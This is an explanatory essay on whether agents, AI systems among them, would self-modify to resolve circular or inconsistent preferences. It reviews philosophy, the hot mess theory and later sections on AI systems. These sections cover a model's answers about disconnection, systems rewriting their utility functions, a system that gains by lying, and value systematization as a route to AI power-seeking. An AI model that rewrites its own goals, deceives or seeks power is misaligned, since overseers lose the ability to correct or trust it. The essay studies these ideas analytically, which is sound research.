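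Even if Alex doesn't know what offers are coming, he can remember the trades he has made. When the dealer offers him C for a third dollar, he can refuse because he has already given that computer up. He then has A and $98, and his loss stays at $2 however long the dealer keeps trying. But Alex would pay a dollar to have C rather than A, so by that preference he would have done better not to trade at all.

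He could also avoid the dealer. This works if the dealer sells nothing else he wants, but someone who avoids every trader who might exploit him will miss a lot of bargains. Avoiding traders also doesn't help an agent that undoes its own work, like Grace's company with three chief executives, because there is nobody to avoid.

The self-torturer knows which offers are coming, so he can plan to stop at setting 50. When he gets there, he will prefer 51. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that he should stick to his plan anyway. On Bratman's view, a rational agent is under some pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and should consider how it will view its choices at the end. If a preference for one more step is enough to make the man revise his plan this week, it will be enough next week too, and he will end up at a setting he regrets.

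Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. Their example is someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never prevents her from finishing the memo, but if she surfs for long enough, she won't have time to write it. She has to stop at a moment when stopping isn't the best thing to do, but she doesn't need to have chosen that moment in advance.

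Precommitment requires less willpower. Someone who means to save for retirement can join a workplace scheme that charges for withdrawals, or promise a friend that she will save. Her taste for small indulgences stays the same, but indulging it may now mean paying a charge or breaking her promise.

Robert Nozick's proposal is harder to classify. He thought people could treat an action as standing for others like it, and respond to what it stands for. After ten weeks, the self-torturer might start to see the next step as standing for every later step, and so feel about it as he feels about setting 1,000. He would then stop, but he would also no longer prefer setting 11 to setting 10, so he seems to have changed his preferences after all.

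### When is it better to change the preferences?

A plan may need attention every time a temptation comes up, whereas a successful change of preferences removes the temptation. Suppose an agent needs 1 unit of effort to resist on each occasion and 5 units to reform. Reform takes less effort overall if the agent expects more than five occasions. If the agent sometimes fails to resist, fewer occasions are enough to make reform the better option.

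A reform may also cover cases the agent hasn't thought of. If Alex's circle comes from weighing price against speed inconsistently, a plan about A, B and C won't help him when the shop starts selling D. Settling how much speed is worth to him will help with D and with every later model. But if the three preferences have no common source, reforming them won't help with D either.

An agent sometimes gains from having a preference or intention rather than from anything it then does. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would be paid in the morning, so by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. Since she knows this at midnight, she may be unable to form the intention.

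David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that she should reason in whatever way best serves her concerns overall, and so should form the plan and drink the toxin. Many people find it absurd to drink it after the money has been paid. Kavka's rules don't allow her to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, but an agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't need one. It could give itself a desire to drink the toxin, collect the money and put up with the illness. This case favours self-modification over planning alone, but the change need not make the agent any more coherent.

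The difference between keeping to a plan and changing one's preferences may also be smaller than it looks. In later work Bratman suggests that when a plan conflicts with what someone currently prefers, she may be under rational pressure to change the preference. If the self-torturer gives in to that pressure at setting 50, he will come to prefer 50 to 51. This fixes only the conflict that was about to hurt him, and he may still prefer 49 to 48, and 301 to 300.

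### Repairing one conflict at a time

Some people who write about AI expect agents in general to behave like this. They think an agent's preferences are more like a collection of habits, each active in certain situations, than a table of values for everything. When the agent notices that two preferences conflict, it adjusts them. It doesn't become a utility maximiser overall, because that would mean overriding many preferences that it still has and that aren't causing problems.

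An agent would repair a conflict between its preferences only if it expects to lose more from the conflict than from the repair. Suppose it has five conflicts with expected losses of 20, 10, 6, 4 and 1, and each repair means a loss of 5. It will repair the first three and leave the other two. If the loss from each repair falls to 2, it will repair the fourth as well. It will repair all five only if that loss is below 1.

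Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove every weakness, provided this didn't use too many resources. He and the people who expect only piecemeal repairs can therefore agree on the threshold for making a repair and disagree about how often a repair meets it. A more capable agent can probably repair a conflict with fewer resources, but it is also likely to have more options and interests, which can conflict in new ways. Someone who learns to sail, for example, has new wishes to fit around her job and her family. Such an agent gets closer to full coherence only if it repairs old conflicts faster than it acquires new ones.

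### Misjudging a change

So far the agent has estimated the effects of a reform correctly. Everitt and colleagues' proof that self-modification does no harm also assumed that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek and colleagues drop this assumption. One of their agents has the right goal and accurate beliefs but may choose an action that is worse than the best by up to a small amount ε. It can receive between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and discounts later value by a factor of γ per step.

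They measure how much of the value attainable from step t onward the agent might lose because of its earlier changes to itself. In the worst case, and up to a constant factor, the loss is

ε / γ^(t−1),

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is all there is to lose. Suppose ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, so that the most the agent could get is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.3 at step 11, 0.8 at step 21 and 2.4 at step 31. By step 45 it has reached 10.

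Discounting explains this growth. A harm that begins far in the future counts for very little today, so a rewrite that will eventually ruin everything can look almost as good as the best available option. An agent that tolerates small errors may accept the rewrite, but the harm will count for much more once it begins. A steeper discount rate therefore makes the deterioration faster.

Agents that always choose the action they judge best do better, even if their knowledge is wrong. If an agent's utility function is slightly off, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), up to a constant factor. With the same numbers, this limit is 2, and it doesn't grow over time. The same is true of an agent with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent may do badly, but being able to modify itself doesn't raise the limit on its loss, because it won't make changes that look worse to it.

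These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent need not perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human operator corrects it. Their agents start with a single utility function, so they have no conflicting preferences to resolve. But an incoherent agent can make the same kind of mistake, and it starts with a weaker guarantee.

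An agent that knows it makes mistakes should therefore ask for a bigger gain before it reforms. Suppose a reform would gain it 10 units if it goes well and lose it 40 if it goes wrong, and let e be the chance that it goes wrong. The agent should go ahead only if

(1 − e) × 10 > e × 40,

which means that e must be below one in five. Plans have an advantage here. An agent that makes a bad plan can usually drop it, but an agent that has given itself bad preferences may not want to change them back.

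### What people do

People seem to live with many of their conflicting preferences. They still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem, as Grace pointed out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Amos Tversky in 1969 and by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in 2002, among others, suggest that intransitive preferences are quite common.

It isn't clear which of the four conditions fails in these cases. Few people would spot the inconsistency in Allais's problem without doing some arithmetic. Almost nobody meets a person who charges for moving a switch between two gambles, and the switch in Yudkowsky's example costs the agent only two cents. Some people may see the inconsistency, decide that certainty is worth paying for and keep both choices. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could point out the conflict, raise the stakes and see who changes their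 mind.

Smokers are a better test, because many of them know about the conflict and expect it to do them great harm. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that present bias can sustain addictive habits even without irresistible cravings. Someone who cares about her health may plan to stop, smoke the next cigarette anyway and regret it. The first three conditions seem to hold for her. She stays as she is because she can't simply stop wanting the next cigarette, and her plans are too weak to override that desire. An AI system that could edit its own preferences wouldn't face the same obstacle, so we can't infer from her case that it would leave its own conflicts unresolved.

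### Are smarter agents more coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, suspected that more intelligent agents are less coherent, the opposite of what we would expect if agents reform once they are clever enough to see the benefit. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people listed 60 entities between them, including machine learning models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody sorted by both.

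Within each category, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He described the survey as a pilot and pointed out several problems with it. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They may also have found clever creatures harder to understand, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so.

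The survey question combined three ideas: how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A woman with a dozen unrelated hobbies that never interfere with each other might do badly on the first and well on the last. Only self-undermining behaviour gives an agent a reason to reform. The survey also compared different entities and didn't follow any of them as it became more intelligent.

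Critics mostly objected to Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions about the danger from AI. A commenter on his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, took him to be arguing that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and called this obviously wrong. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thought it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings.

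Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this. He suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, and another has a capability of 100 and applies 30%. The second is more effective, at 30 compared with 9, but it also wastes 70 units of capability, while the first wastes 1. On this account, more capable agents can have more to gain from reform even while they are less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein also allowed that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent.

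### Do language models contradict themselves more?

Sohl-Dickstein and others later tested the idea on language models in a project from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as

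variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors are all scatter scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question by length, the longer ones were less consistent with each other, although the two groups had similar average accuracy.

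The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

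A model can have high error-incoherence and still be reliable. In the software tasks, a program passes or fails each test. Suppose a model passes a single test on 27 of 30 attempts. Its average score is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. A model that passes only 3 times out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 10%. With a single test, the measure always equals the pass rate, so the better model counts as the more incoherent one. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean a decline in competence. The link to pass rate doesn't explain the finding about length, though, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar scores.

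*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint. By the paper's measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias is highly "incoherent", while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The critic also thinks the paper overstated its results on model size, since consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that they had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

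Neither kind of consistency implies the other. The man with circular preferences about pizza could make the same choice from each pair of toppings 30 times in a row. His answers would have no variance, and the seller could still take his money. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between two toppings could choose between them at random every time, so its answers would vary a lot.

The safety questions come closest to testing preferences, because some are about the model's own survival or whether it would accept changes to its training objectives. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time it was asked. This is some evidence that it had no settled preference, or at least none that reliably affected its answers. But Hägele and colleagues didn't offer it a series of trades, so their results don't show whether its preferences run in a circle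 or have gaps.

None of the models had a chance to change their own preferences, either. Their consistency depends on how their developers trained them and how the experimenters sampled their answers. For example, the experimenters got more consistent results by averaging several answers. A commenter on the critical post noted that AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can keep to a task for longer, which is a reason to expect training to make them more coherent in that respect. AI Impacts likewise notes that an agent's creators can respond to its incoherence if they have power over it.

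If each new generation of models made fewer circular choices than the last, that wouldn't be evidence of self-modification, since training could produce the whole trend in models that never considered their own preferences. A joint rise in intelligence and coherence might well be a warning sign, as Sohl-Dickstein suggested. But to test for self-modification, researchers would have to stop training a system, let it discover a conflict among its preferences, give it the means to change them, and see whether it did.

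## What preferences would the agent end up with?

An agent can have a good reason to become coherent without knowing which coherent preferences to adopt. For example, the agent saving for a library had a reason to stop trading in a circle, but the library would have received almost the same amount whether the agent ranked A, B or C first.

### Ways of breaking a circle

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences:

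| Preference it reverses | New ranking | Preferences it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A over B, B over C |
| A over B | B, C, A | B over C, C over A |
| B over C | C, A, B | C over A, A over B |

The three repairs put different items first, but they are equally small, so an agent that only wants to change as little as possible can't choose among them. It could give up its weakest preference, if its preferences differ in strength and those strengths don't vary with the circumstances. Or it may already have a favourite when all three items are on offer, which it could rank first. The imagined opponent in Carlsmith's dialogue plans to stick to whichever option she would pick from all three. If that is B, she could rank B first, which reverses only her preference for A over B.

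Preferences about other items can also narrow the choice. Suppose there is a fourth item, D, and the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. It also prefers A to C and B to D. Reversing its preference for D over A gives it the consistent ranking A, B, C, D. Reversing any other single preference leaves at least one circle. For example, if it comes to prefer C to A, it still prefers A to B, B to D and D to A. An agent that wants to change as little as possible has only one option. So we can predict a reform fairly well if one preference conflicts with many that are otherwise consistent, but not if the agent's preferences are inconsistent throughout.

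The result may also depend on what the agent is holding when it notices that its preferences are circular. Suppose it holds A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A again. If it notices at the first offer and refuses, it keeps A and comes to prefer A to C, which puts A first in its ranking. If it notices at the second offer, it keeps C and ranks C first. If it notices at the third, it keeps B and ranks B first.

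Market prices can determine the ranking if the agent wants the items only to sell them. If A sells for $3, B for $2 and C for $4, it should rank C first, then A, then B. It loses nothing it cares about by giving up its preference for B over C, because that preference was a mistake about how to make money. Prices are less help to someone who wants to eat the fruit she buys, because they don't determine whether she would rather eat an apple or a pear.

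### A repair that fails

Some attempts to fix circular preferences leave them circular. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It prefers oranges when it compares the two directly, but it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, which it values the same as oranges, and this implies that pears are better. The agent tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally. Bananas are then as good as pears, but the agent still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

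The agent still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it now considers bananas, oranges and pears equally good. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. The agent does lose money slightly more slowly, though. Suppose it pays a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and swaps equally good fruits for free. Starting with an apple, it used to pay for a pear, pay for an orange, swap that for a banana, and pay to get the apple back, losing three cents a round. Now it can swap the pear for a banana for free, so it loses only two cents a round, but a trader who keeps repeating the swaps can still take all its money.

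If the agent keeps changing its preferences so that it values pairs of fruits equally, it eventually becomes coherent. Valuing pears and apples equally cuts the loss to one cent a round, and valuing apples and bananas equally removes it. But by then the agent considers all four fruits equally good. It would have done better to reverse its preference for pears over apples at the start, because that one change would have given it a consistent ranking, with apples first, bananas and oranges tied, and pears last.

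Grace thought failures like this were probably rarer than successful repairs, but she wasn't sure, and she didn't know whether the example was a good model of real incoherent systems. Her broader point was that an agent making one repair after another, each with whatever odd mind it has at the time, may not get steadily closer to maximising a sensible utility function.

One commenter replied that people worried about the most capable AI systems can't rely on them to fail such a simple task. This answers the fruit example well, since an agent that could redesign itself could surely check its preferences among four fruits for cycles. But it doesn't explain how the agent would choose among the repairs that work. Any agent can get a consistent ranking by putting the fruits in alphabetical order, but it is harder to find a ranking that preserves what the agent cared about, and more intelligence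 may not help if its preferences conflict about that. The commenter added that the task is easy if the fruits are only means to something else, because the agent can look up their prices.

### Would the reformed agent resemble the old one?

In her 2021 essay, Grace guessed that reformed agents would tend to resemble their former selves, but with less conflict. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She expected that it would be more likely to settle on a rate of exactly twelve than to start wanting red squares, a ride on a dolphin, or one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

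Any single price in the range would remove the conflict, not just twelve. But if the market price is thirteen, an agent that settled on twelve will sell its red balls, while one that settled on fourteen will buy more. Both resemble the original agent, but they end up with very different collections.

Grace also expected reformed agents to be more goal-directed. She uses the term roughly as Shah does, for agents that behave similarly across situations and gather resources. Coherent agents waste less, so on average they should pursue their goals more forcefully. If they also keep roughly the goals they had, each agent should become more goal-directed as it reforms. But an agent whose goals changed more, such as one that came to want a dolphin ride in a world full of balls but with no dolphins within reach, might be perfectly coherent and less goal-directed than before.

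Her last guess is that agents that reform their preferences will rarely end up like Alex, the creature that only twitches, or indifferent to everything. AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and she expects them to end up caring about the same things, but more consistently and shrewdly. The agent that evens out its fruit preferences is an exception, at least when it comes to fruit.

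Grace presented these as initially plausible hypotheses about a topic too big for her to investigate properly. She noted that there may be no well-defined right way to correct incoherent preferences, and that what an agent does may simply depend on its design. AI Impacts later repeated the hypotheses and called them plausible.

A more goal-directed agent need not be obsessed with one thing. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one participant pointed out that people pursue several goals at once and often settle for less than the most they could get of each. A coherent agent can do this too. Suppose it has 100 hours to divide between music and gardening, and the utility of each is the square root of the hours it spends. If it divides them equally, its total utility is

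√50 + √50 ≈ 14.1,

compared with √100 = 10 if it spends them all on one.

Grace had claimed that anything with weak goals has reason to reform into an expected utility maximiser. Without calling this false, Ngo replied that he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be such a maximiser, and he didn't think anyone else did either. Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, took up Ngo's comparison with health points in a game. He suggested that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors do best in an emergency by assigning health points to patients, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that this could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he thought that understanding goals requires an account of the concepts, instincts and desires behind them. On this view, "values red balls at twelve blue balls" could usefully summarise a reformed agent without explaining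 what had changed inside it.

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood him, and that he had been arguing against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must care about something. He accepted her argument for agents that already care about fairly simple things. That condition also supports her guess about where reform leads, because a fixed price for red balls is much simpler than a utility function that rewards one exact sequence of purchases. Grace and Shah agreed that coherence arguments could explain how an agent that has weak goals and acts on them only sometimes comes to pursue them consistently. Grace thought this effect might be substantial for anything with even slight goals, or might be weak except in agents that are already almost fully goal-directed.

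*Value systematization* suggests that reform may take an agent further from its starting point. It describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who keeps her promises and doesn't read other people's letters might come to see both as ways of respecting people's trust. That could help her decide what to do when she can keep a promise only by opening someone's letter. It could also lead her to object to advertising, which neither of her old rules covered. She would act much as before in familiar situations but might act unexpectedly in new ones. The post describes this process as the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad goals that conflict with people's and give the systems a reason to seize power.

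### Making preferences conditional

An agent might also become coherent without changing its behaviour. One writer on AI alignment suggested that it could make its preferences depend on the circumstances. The agent with circular preferences would then value taking A when choosing between A and B, B when choosing between B and C, and C when choosing between C and A, and would no longer rank A, B and C themselves. These preferences don't conflict, because they apply to different situations. A utility function that assigns 1 to each of these choices and 0 to any other would fit them.

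The writer thought this would come most naturally to AI models that learn to predict text. An ideal predictor can continue a story in which someone gets rich or one in which she loses everything, and it has no preference about which happens in the world. Its only preference is to give the right output for each input, so its preferences are already conditional. If training accidentally left such a model with a circular preference about the world, making that preference conditional would be a simple repair, whereas replacing its conditional preferences with goals for the world would create many new conflicts. Most people are in the opposite position, because if they made one preference conditional, they might have to do the same to others that depend on it, and they probably wouldn't like the result.

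An agent that makes its circular preferences conditional still loses money. The agent with the library fund would still go round the cycle ten times, and the library would still get only 70 units. Conditional preferences might therefore appeal to an agent that dislikes inconsistency for its own sake, but not to one that wants more influence over the future. The writer also expected agents that stop their losses to end up controlling more resources than agents that only make their losses consistent with their preferences.

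### Would it choose the most influential preferences?

An agent that makes its preferences coherent to gain influence still judges the change by its present preferences. It therefore has reason to adopt different preferences only if doing so would help bring about what it wants now, not merely because they would be the most influential.

This can happen when other people respond to what an agent wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI system that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment is worth 10 to the system and the reward costs it 2. Once Alice has treated it well, it gains nothing by paying her. She foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets 0. But if it visibly rewrites its utility function so that it would hate to break the promise, she can trust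 it, and by its original standard it gets

10 − 2 = 8.

A reputation for honesty might achieve the same thing if the system expects many such dealings. But a system that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can always regain other agents' trust with another rewrite, so they may rely less on its reputation.

Other changes would make the system harder to deal with. If it has to agree with someone on how to split $100, it may gain by coming to hate any share below $80, because the other side would rather have $20 than nothing. But if both sides do this, both get nothing. Making itself unable to lie can also be a mistake. Suppose the system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they are unsure. These outcomes are worth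 10, 0 and 7 to the system, respectively. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. On average it gets 5. If everyone knows it might lie, attackers stay unsure and it gets 7.

These systems start with a single utility function, but an incoherent agent could use the same reasoning to choose between repairs. Suppose sellers can see the most that the agent with the red balls will pay, and charge that amount. If the agent mainly buys red balls, it should settle on a price of ten rather than fifteen, as long as sellers will still accept ten. If it mainly sells them, and buyers can see the least it will accept, it should settle on fifteen. It already found both prices acceptable, so it can choose between them based on how others will respond.

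An agent's neighbours affect how much of its original goal it gives up. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to keep its goal, because it needn't care how they treat it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goal somewhat. If many equally advanced agents compete for the resources they need to survive, each might give up almost everything it originally wanted. If agents that devote a larger share of their utility function to influencing others get more resources, and falling slightly behind is fatal, each agent has to raise that share whenever its rivals do, and the share approaches 100%.

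The systems would do better by agreeing on a limit, but one of them could cheat by showing its altered utility function only to a neighbour it wanted to influence. The systems might also end up with different preferences. An aggressive system does well against passive ones, but two aggressive systems waste resources fighting, so a mixture of the two types may last.

This extreme result requires the systems to share the same technology and fail to coordinate. Even then, much of the convergence would come from selection, since any system that refused to change would not survive. A single agent changing its own preferences in a less hostile world has no such reason to give up nearly everything it cares about.

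### Drift over repeated changes

Even if each change to an agent's preferences is an improvement by the preferences it has at the time, a series of changes can be a disaster by its original ones. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one system wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

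Suppose the paperclip system could have made 30 paperclips alone and expected 40 from the alliance. War would now leave the allies with 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. By their shared utility function, war is worth

1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 20 = 20,

and giving in is worth

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 100 = 50.

So the systems give in, and the first system now hates paperclips, even though it agreed to both changes and made the first change to get more paperclips.

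The agent could have protected itself by adding a condition to the first change, so that it would hate to make any later change that was worse by its original goal. It would then have refused the third system's demand, because war leaves 20 paperclips and giving in leaves none. If it adds such a condition every time it changes, it will only make changes that are better by all its past utility functions. But its original self may not want it to keep adding conditions, because conditions that protect later goals could prevent changes that would produce more paperclips.

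The condition can also make the system less trustworthy. A thumbtack maximiser has little reason to rely on an ally's new preference for thumbtacks if the next change could easily erase it. It may also suspect the ally of hiding a program that will later restore its old goal. An ally that has really changed has the same worry about its former self, and may spend resources searching its own code for such a program.

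Even with a condition that works perfectly, the original goal may lose most of its weight. The system compares the number of paperclips it expects if it accepts a change with the number it expects if it refuses. If refusing would mean its destruction, it may accept a cut in the weight on paperclips from 50% to 5%, because it would still expect to make more paperclips than if it were destroyed. Miller and colleagues think that in a competitive environment the weight could keep shrinking but would probably never reach zero. They allow that a system might abandon its original goal once it had completely satisfied that goal, or if the goal turned out to make no sense. For example, a system that wanted to send as many souls as possible to heaven might abandon that goal if it concluded that there is no heaven.

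An incoherent agent has no original utility function to use in such a condition, but it may have a basic preference it can use instead. The agent with the library fund could refuse any later change that would leave the library with less money. This would protect the library's money but not the preference for C over A, which the agent gave up when it ranked A first. If it had instead required every change to be better by all three of its circular preferences, it could never have made the first repair.
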